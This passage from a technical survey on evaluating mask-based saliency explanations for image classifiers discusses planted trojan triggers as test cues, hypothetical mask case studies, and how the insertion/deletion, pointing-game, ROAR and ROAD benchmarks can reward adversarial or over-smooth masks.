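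A mask that fails to transfer to another network may still be right. For example, one network might use a yellow ear tag as the sign of a diseased calf, while a network trained on another farm's photographs wouldn't. A mask that showed only the tag would fail on the second network, although it showed the problem the auditor was looking for. Even two networks with the same design and training data can require different pixels, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments with sufficient subsets. Transfer is therefore more useful for supporting a mask than for rejecting one, especially when the auditor suspects an unusual cue.

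### Planting evidence in a known place

All these tests leave some doubt, because nobody knows what the classifier used. An investigator can remove that doubt by training a classifier to use a known cue and checking whether the mask search finds it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted cues, known as trojans or backdoors, in a network's training data. They added a small picture to one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the labels to match, so that a smiley face anywhere in an image, for example, meant "bullfrog". The pictures measured 64 × 64 pixels in photographs of 224 × 224, with edges blurred so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. After training, the four triggers of this type worked in 92% to 98% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by 2.9 percentage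 points.

Casper and colleagues ran 16 saliency methods on 100 images containing a trigger, using a ResNet50 and a VGG19, and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it on average, but only modestly.

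None of the 16 methods optimises a mask, so the results don't show how well a mask search would do. Two of the four triggers worked only on a particular kind of photograph. For example, adding a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a goose, but the network was trained to ignore the strawberry in other images. The goose classification therefore depended on both the strawberry and the wolf, and a correct map that highlighted both would correlate less well with the strawberry's position.

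An auditor who doubts a mask could plant a trigger that resembles the suspected cue in a copy of the classifier, then run the search with the original settings. If the search misses a planted ear tag, its failure to highlight the tags in real photographs is weak evidence that the classifier ignores them. If the search finds the trigger, it could still miss the natural cue, which may be harder to find. A trigger of 64 × 64 pixels covers 8% of a photograph, whereas a 12 × 12 tag covers 0.3%, and Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly.

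#### Rules with more than one cue

Kim and colleagues control the whole task instead of adding one trigger. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They label the images by a chosen rule, train a network and test it on new images with every combination of objects that the rule covers. Near-perfect accuracy on each combination confirms that the network follows the intended rule.

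One test used seven rules for assigning labels. Two depend on a single object each, such as "label 1 if the large box is present". The other five combine objects. One of these gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Another bases the label on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if it isn't. For each rule, the test measured how much of a saliency map's total value fell on the relevant objects and how much on the irrelevant ones.

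With the single-object rules, most methods placed more than half of their value on the right object on average. The plain gradient was one of the exceptions, even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test. The share on the right object fell when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, although the network still did not use them. Every method did worse with the combined rules, and only one method, on one rule, kept more than half of its value on the relevant objects in every relevant combination tested. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, the worst-case results were poor even for the single-object rules.

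Here too, the methods were mostly based on gradients and none was a mask search, but the same rules would be a good test for one. For example, if the label needs both boxes, a preservation mask should keep both. If the rule is "label 1 if the large box is present", a photograph without a large box gets the label 0 because the box is missing. A correct explanation would have no object to highlight, so any neat region in the mask would be an artefact. Real classifiers may also rely on the absence of something, which a mask over the existing pixels cannot show directly.

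If a search fails on simple shapes, we have little reason to trust it on anything harder, though a search that succeeds on them may still fail on photographs.

### Two hypothetical masks

The following two cases are hypothetical, and the class probabilities in them are invented.

#### A fragmented mask over a lighthouse

A deletion mask for a photograph of a lighthouse consists of 40 specks, each about 5 pixels wide. Together they cover 2% of the image and lower the class probability from 0.97 to 0.04. With the mask thresholded at 0.5, the probability is 0.07, so the effect doesn't depend on faint changes.

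Moving the mask by three pixels raises the probability to about 0.80. This result could be misleading because the specks are so small, so the investigator widens each one by three pixels on every side and moves the mask again. Each widened speck still covers its original position, but the probability is now 0.52. The probability should have stayed close to 0.04 if all the specks were real evidence. With a grey fill-in instead of the blurred one, the original mask gives 0.66. At least part of the mask's effect therefore depends on exact alignment and on the fill-in.

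The investigator repeats the search from eight starting masks. Three specks on the lantern at the top of the tower appear every time, while the other 37 end up in different places. Removing a 20 × 20 pixel square around the lantern lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.41, and showing only that square on a blurred background gives 0.62. A sky square of the same size has almost no effect in either direction. After the investigator randomises the model's weights, the specks on the lantern disappear.

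The lantern is probably evidence, but the classifier also uses something else, because the probability is still 0.41 without the lantern. The instability suggests that many of the other specks are adversarial, but some could be interchangeable cues, so the investigator shouldn't report them either as evidence or as proof that the classifier is unreliable.

#### A fuzzy mask over a calf's head

The second case is the earlier image of the calf with the ear tag. A search with an 8-pixel Gaussian filter produced a preservation mask that is a soft blob over the animal's head. The composite image has a class probability of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the blurred fill-in alone. The result also holds with small shifts of the mask and different fill-ins, which isn't surprising for such a wide blob. So far, the calf's face is a plausible source of the evidence.

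Thresholding the mask at 0.5 leaves more than 1,000 pixels and a probability of 0.93. Thresholding it at 0.9 leaves only a disc of about 140 pixels, mostly on a yellow ear tag, and the probability is still 0.90. When the investigator repeats the search with a filter of 3 pixels instead of 8, the mask shrinks to a region about 14 pixels wide around the tag.

The investigator removes the tag from the original photograph, widens the hole by three pixels so that no yellow border remains, and fills it by inpainting. The probability falls to 0.08, whereas removing a patch of the same size from the calf's cheek leaves it at 0.95. These results would be hard to explain if the classifier were relying on the face. If the label had disappeared at the higher threshold and removing the tag had made no difference, the face would have remained a reasonable explanation, although the mask still wouldn't show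 which part of it mattered.

The last check does not require a mask. The investigator pastes the yellow tag into 50 photographs of healthy, untagged calves, and the classifier labels 46 of them "diseased calf". When the investigator pastes in a blue tag of the same size instead, the label changes in only two photographs, which shows that the classifier is responding to the yellow tag.

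## How benchmark scores reward faulty masks

The tests in the previous section examine one mask or one search, but papers that propose a new method usually rely on average scores over hundreds or thousands of images. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. A method can rank well while producing faulty masks, because the common scores reward properties that such masks often have.

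### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that need no human annotations. For the deletion score, a program sets pixels to a constant colour a few at a time, from most to least salient, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order. A higher insertion score is better.

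With five steps of 20% each, the probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_5$ give an area of

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{p_0}{2}+p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4+\frac{p_5}{2}\right).$$

The table applies this to two invented masks for a photograph of a dog. The first mask ranks the dog's head highest, and the second is an adversarial speckle.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
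| Deletion, head | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Deletion, speckle | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Insertion, head | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, speckle | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The speckle gets the better deletion score because it breaks the classification at the first step, and the early steps largely determine the area under the curve. Published differences between methods are often smaller than the one in this example. On ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.108 for their own method and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, so even a modest effect from adversarial patterns could change the ranking.

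The choice of fill-in makes this worse. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because a sharp-edged region on a flat canvas can create false evidence. An oval region, for example, might make the classifier predict "balloon". For deletion they still use a flat colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings and "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". An adversarial mask also fools the classifier quickly, as do the scattered black squares in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test.

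Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, tested how well the scores detect a map of pure random noise. They compared 16 kinds of map, including the noise, on 15 combinations of dataset and network. The noise had an average deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. A map with no information about the classifier should rank last, but the deletion score ranked the noise last in only 2 of the 15 combinations. The insertion score ranked it last in 11 combinations with a black canvas and in 12 with a blurred one.

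*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion scores improve as a map becomes coarser, while deletion scores improve as it becomes sharper. It explains that insertion starts from an almost empty image, where a spread-out map adds useful secondary information early. This can raise the insertion score of an over-smooth mask. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), occlusion had a lower insertion score than a random baseline in three of four comparisons. Yet occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector at finding the triggers planted by Casper and colleagues. The experiments used different images and settings, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that insertion ranks methods by how well they find the evidence.

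#### Different fill-ins, different winners

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill-in, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a fill-in that suited it.

The way a benchmark alters pixels provably affects which saliency method scores best, even with a linear classifier. Suppose two pixels have weights of 5 and 1 and brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9. Turning them black changes the logit by 0.5 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the logit by 2.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Integrated gradients and RISE, which take brightness into account, are therefore among the best possible methods when pixels are turned black, while the plain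 gradient, which ignores brightness, is the best when noise is added.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fill-ins, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a sign of reliability. They measured how unusual each composite was for the network by comparing the internal activations it produced with those produced by ordinary images. About 80% of the insertion score came from composites far outside the normal range, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from composites within it. Insertion may therefore mainly measure how quickly a map restores an image the network can process normally.

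None of the existing fill-ins they tested removed information well while keeping the composites fairly normal. They propose generating a fill-in image for each network that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. They report that this improves the trade-off, but it requires access to the network's internals.

#### Only the order of the pixels counts

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that the two scores use only the order of the saliency values and ignore their size. A map with the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same score as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the first looks sharp and the second almost uniform. An investigator who reads the width of a fuzzy mask as the extent of the evidence can therefore be wrong even when the score is good. The paper also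 proposes scores for sparsity and for calibration, meaning how well the saliency values match the effect on the classifier.

A prematurely saturated mask, like any near-binary mask, leaves most pixels tied, so most of the curve depends on how the program breaks the ties. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest changing all tied pixels at once and holding the curve constant over an interval that matches their area. This removes the arbitrary choice, but the score still doesn't show whether the search fixed the mask values too early.

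The curves are still used despite these problems. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) evaluates saliency methods on 500 images by changing 1.8% of the pixels at a time. It uses a blurred fill-in for both scores to reduce adversarial effects, and adds its own score for fine detail.

### Optimising the score that judges the mask

A mask search has an advantage over other methods on these benchmarks because its objective is close to the score. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search looks for a small region whose removal makes the class probability collapse, which produces a steep deletion curve. For an ablation path, the match is almost exact. Sagemüller and Verdier show that sorting the pixels of any saliency map defines a path, so their path scores generalise the pixel-removal scores. If a path removes the most salient pixels first, its dissipating score is 1 minus the deletion score.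 If it removes the least salient first, its retaining score is the insertion score with the steps in reverse, provided both use the same fill-in.

A search that maximises such a score will use anything that raises it, including adversarial patterns. The benchmark then computes nearly the same quantity, so the exploit scores well there too. Cai and colleagues, whose own proposal appears below, cite a 2024 study by Wang and Wang that makes the same point without a saliency method. Optimising the order of removal directly produces a sequence that changes the prediction as much as possible but doesn't describe how the model works.

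In 2019, Qi and colleagues reported that I-GOS, which included measures against adversarial masks, outperformed the best existing methods, especially on insertion and deletion. In its 2021 retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the research group acknowledged that I-GOS tends to find adversarial masks. These break up the important features enough to minimise the deletion score but often don't cover them fully, so the classifier is less confident when given only the masked part. The problem was worse at higher resolutions.

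The group's later method, iGOS++, raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% on 28 × 28 masks and at full resolution. But iGOS++ also optimises a preservation mask, which brings its objective closer to the insertion score. The improvement shows that the new masks preserve the class better, which matters, but it isn't independent evidence that the masks show what the classifier used on the original photograph. The same applies to Singh and Namboodiri's schedule of 20 masks, whose objective is practically an insertion curve computed from logits.

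Methods without gradients can have the same advantage. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) presents a method that hides parts of the image and outperformed all its competitors on insertion. The paper says this was expected because the method's maps come from changes to the input comparable to those the score uses. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the classifier itself to score well on insertion and deletion. This might make the classifier easier to explain, but the scores can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

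A fairer comparison would use a fill-in and a removal procedure that the search did not optimise the mask against. Running the search for wrong labels too, as in the soundness test, makes an exploit easier to notice.

#### A score based on adversarial perturbations

Nieradzik and colleagues propose making much smaller changes to pixels instead of removing them. They use the gradient to move every pixel by one brightness level, out of 255, in the direction that most reduces support for the class. Then they undo these changes in the order given by the saliency map. The faster the class probability recovers, the better the score.

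The composites remain close to the original photograph, and the score ranked the random map last in all 15 combinations. The score's rankings were also more consistent across datasets and networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

The new score is also circular. For such small changes, undoing the change at one pixel restores support roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient there, so ranking pixels by gradient size is nearly optimal by construction. As expected, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the plain gradient took the first two places. The score therefore tests whether a map locates the network's sensitivity to tiny changes. A mask that exploits this sensitivity could score very well even if it is the kind of mask an auditor wants to reject.

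### The pointing game

The pointing game counts how often a map's highest point falls on the annotated object. On ResNet50, Sagemüller and Verdier compared their method with Grad-CAM and with always choosing the image centre. They used 1,000 images from each of two datasets, more than they used to compare filters and saturation strengths.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
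|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 70.9% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Best ablation-path method | 84.3% | 64.8% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.5% | 80.4% | 57.1% | 49.2% |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always choosing the centre of the image scores 70.9% on PASCAL VOC without using the classifier. A method that scores 75% there beats this baseline by only about four points. COCO and the difficult subsets are more informative because the centre baseline does much worse on them. The result for ablation paths may be slightly inflated because the settings were chosen through tests on the first 100 of the evaluation images.

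The scoring rule suits an over-smooth mask because only the location of the peak counts. A blob that covers the object and half of its surroundings gets a full score if its peak is in the right place. Even if a search has little real evidence to follow, a smooth peak near the middle of the image is likely to score a hit. A peak on an object that the classifier can't use also counts. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' images with two objects of the same class, a map whose peak lay on the object in the unusable zone would score a hit.

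The game also penalises some correct maps. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road to recognise a car. A map that highlights the road is correct, but its highest point falls outside the car and counts as a miss. For the polar bear classifier that detects only snow, a perfect saliency method would score zero, while one that always highlighted the animal would score 100%. The benchmark is least reliable when the classifier has the kind of fault an auditor is looking for. Nieradzik and colleagues make the same objection to using object outlines as ground truth, since these show which regions a network *should* use.

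Sagemüller and Verdier agree that the misses may be the most revealing cases, and suggest that their lower scores might reflect greater sensitivity to unstable classifier behaviour. A poor search would lower the scores in the same way, though, and the pointing game can't distinguish between these explanations. They use it mainly as a starting point for comparing settings of their own method. Planted cues are a better basis for a benchmark.

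### Remove and retrain

Insertion and deletion have a common weakness. When the probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the strangeness of the composite. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to separate the two. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked pixels, say 30%, from every image.
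3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as better, because it suggests that the map identified the pixels that carried the information.

The new classifier has been trained on images with holes, so their unfamiliarity should no longer matter. This method takes a lot of computation, especially with optimised masks. At the 40 seconds per image that Trędowicz and colleagues report, computing masks for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet would take about 590 days on one graphics card.

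#### The bias towards blurry masks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a better ROAR score need not mean that a saliency map contains more information about the model. In their counterexample, each image has two pixels, independently black or white, and the label is the colour of the first. The map ranks one pixel higher, depending on what the model supposedly used, and each case is equally likely. After ROAR removes the top-ranked pixel, a retrained classifier can reach 75% accuracy, because the first pixel survives in half the cases.

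If we replace every map with one that always rates the first pixel higher, the new maps are identical for every model, so they contain no information about any of them. But ROAR now always removes the first pixel, so accuracy falls to 50% and the new maps score better.

The theory behind this is the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $A$ be the saliency map, $\tilde A$ the map after some processing that uses nothing but $A$, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the model together with the explanation method. Then

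$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ measures shared information. ROAR, however, measures how much information about the *label* remains in the altered image, and this can change in either direction.

To see whether this matters in practice, Song and colleagues blurred finished maps slightly with a Gaussian filter and repeated the benchmark. They used two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and one of bird photographs, CUB-200. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74.

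These counts are weaker evidence of a bias than they appear. Blurring can make the information in a noisy map easier to use, as averaging does with repeated measurements, even though it adds no information. A comparison of two random masks on CUB-200 avoids this problem, since neither mask depends on the model.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
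| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can still recognise a bird in an image with thousands of tiny holes, but a solid rectangle removes whole parts of the bird. ROAR would therefore rank a randomly placed rectangle far above random specks, and an over-smooth mask has the same advantage over a fragmented one. Across the unprocessed maps, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the score and advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

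#### ROAR's hidden assumption

In Hooker and colleagues' original tests of ROAR, many popular methods did no better than random removal. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute this to ROAR's unstated assumption that a good map identifies *all* the pixels that could reveal the label. But a saliency map describes what one model uses, and a model may not use evidence it doesn't need. If a classifier recognises birds by their beaks, a correct map highlights the beaks. Once these are removed, the retrained classifier can learn to use the feet.

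They call the second cause the Sign issue. Many methods give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so the negative ones remain, even though they may lie on the object. Suppose the logits are 2 for "kite" and 0 for "parachute", which gives "kite" a probability of 0.88. A feature that adds 1 to the first logit and 2 to the second lowers this to 0.73. The feature supports "kite" but gets a negative value because it supports "parachute" more. Once other evidence is gone, the feature may be very useful to a retrained classifier. A preservation mask has a similar problem because it gives 0 both to irrelevant pixels and to pixels that count against the class.

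Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. In their fastest version, they retrain only the last layer of the original network, using a tenth of the data. This takes about a hundredth as long as full retraining and keeps the test closer to the model being examined.

With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR ranked the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients below random removal on three small datasets. Under the new schemes, integrated gradients consistently came first. Cai and colleagues had expected this from theory, and they treat the agreement as support for the schemes. On Swin, a vision transformer, integrated gradients did hardly better than random selection, but they attribute this failure to the explanation method. They give plausible reasons, including gradients that vanish along much of the method's path,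 but the result should still lower confidence in the schemes, because it contradicts the same theory that was used to support them.

### How a mask's outline can reveal the label

A retrained classifier can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as Carter and colleagues' networks may have done. Suppose every image in a dataset shows a cat or a dog in the middle of a lawn. A faulty explanation method keeps only the top left corner if the original classifier predicts "cat" and only the bottom right corner if it predicts "dog", and turns everything else black. Both corners contain only grass, so the kept pixels reveal nothing about the animal. But a retrained classifier can infer the label from the position of the corner, and will always be correct if the original predictions were.

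Under a keep-and-retrain scheme, this worthless method gets a perfect score. Under ROAR, the same kind of leak lowers the score, because accuracy stays high if the removed corners are black and their position reveals the class. An accurate mask can also score badly, since a hole in the exact shape of a cat still identifies the cat. Freezing most of the network, as Cai and colleagues do, makes such a code harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

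Rong and colleagues identified this leak in their 2022 paper on a consistent evaluation strategy and proposed remove-and-debias (ROAD). ROAD estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the borders of the hole hard to find. The composites also look more natural, so retraining is less necessary. In the lawn example, grass would spread from the kept corner across the picture, and the classifier would have much less information to use.

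ROAD doesn't remove the bias towards blurry masks. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD estimates missing pixels from their neighbours, which works best for small scattered holes, so a solid hole still destroys more information. Cai and colleagues also object that most saliency methods explain a prediction relative to a particular fill-in, so a benchmark with a different fill-in may score a map on a comparison it wasn't meant to describe.

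The code can also arise unintentionally. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train one network to select pixels and a second to predict the label from the selection. When trained together, the first network can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of pixels, and the second can learn to decode it. The digit masks that kept solid rectangles and avoided the digit were an example. Phang and colleagues' pool of classifiers carries a similar risk because those classifiers keep training on the masks they help to produce.

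Jethani and colleagues propose evaluating selections with a separate network trained on randomly masked images. Random masks carry no code, so this network cannot learn one. In 2023, *Don't be fooled* extended the concern to any explanation method that receives the true label. A network trained on random masks still offers little protection against an outline that resembles a familiar object, such as Kolek and colleagues' artificial barn.
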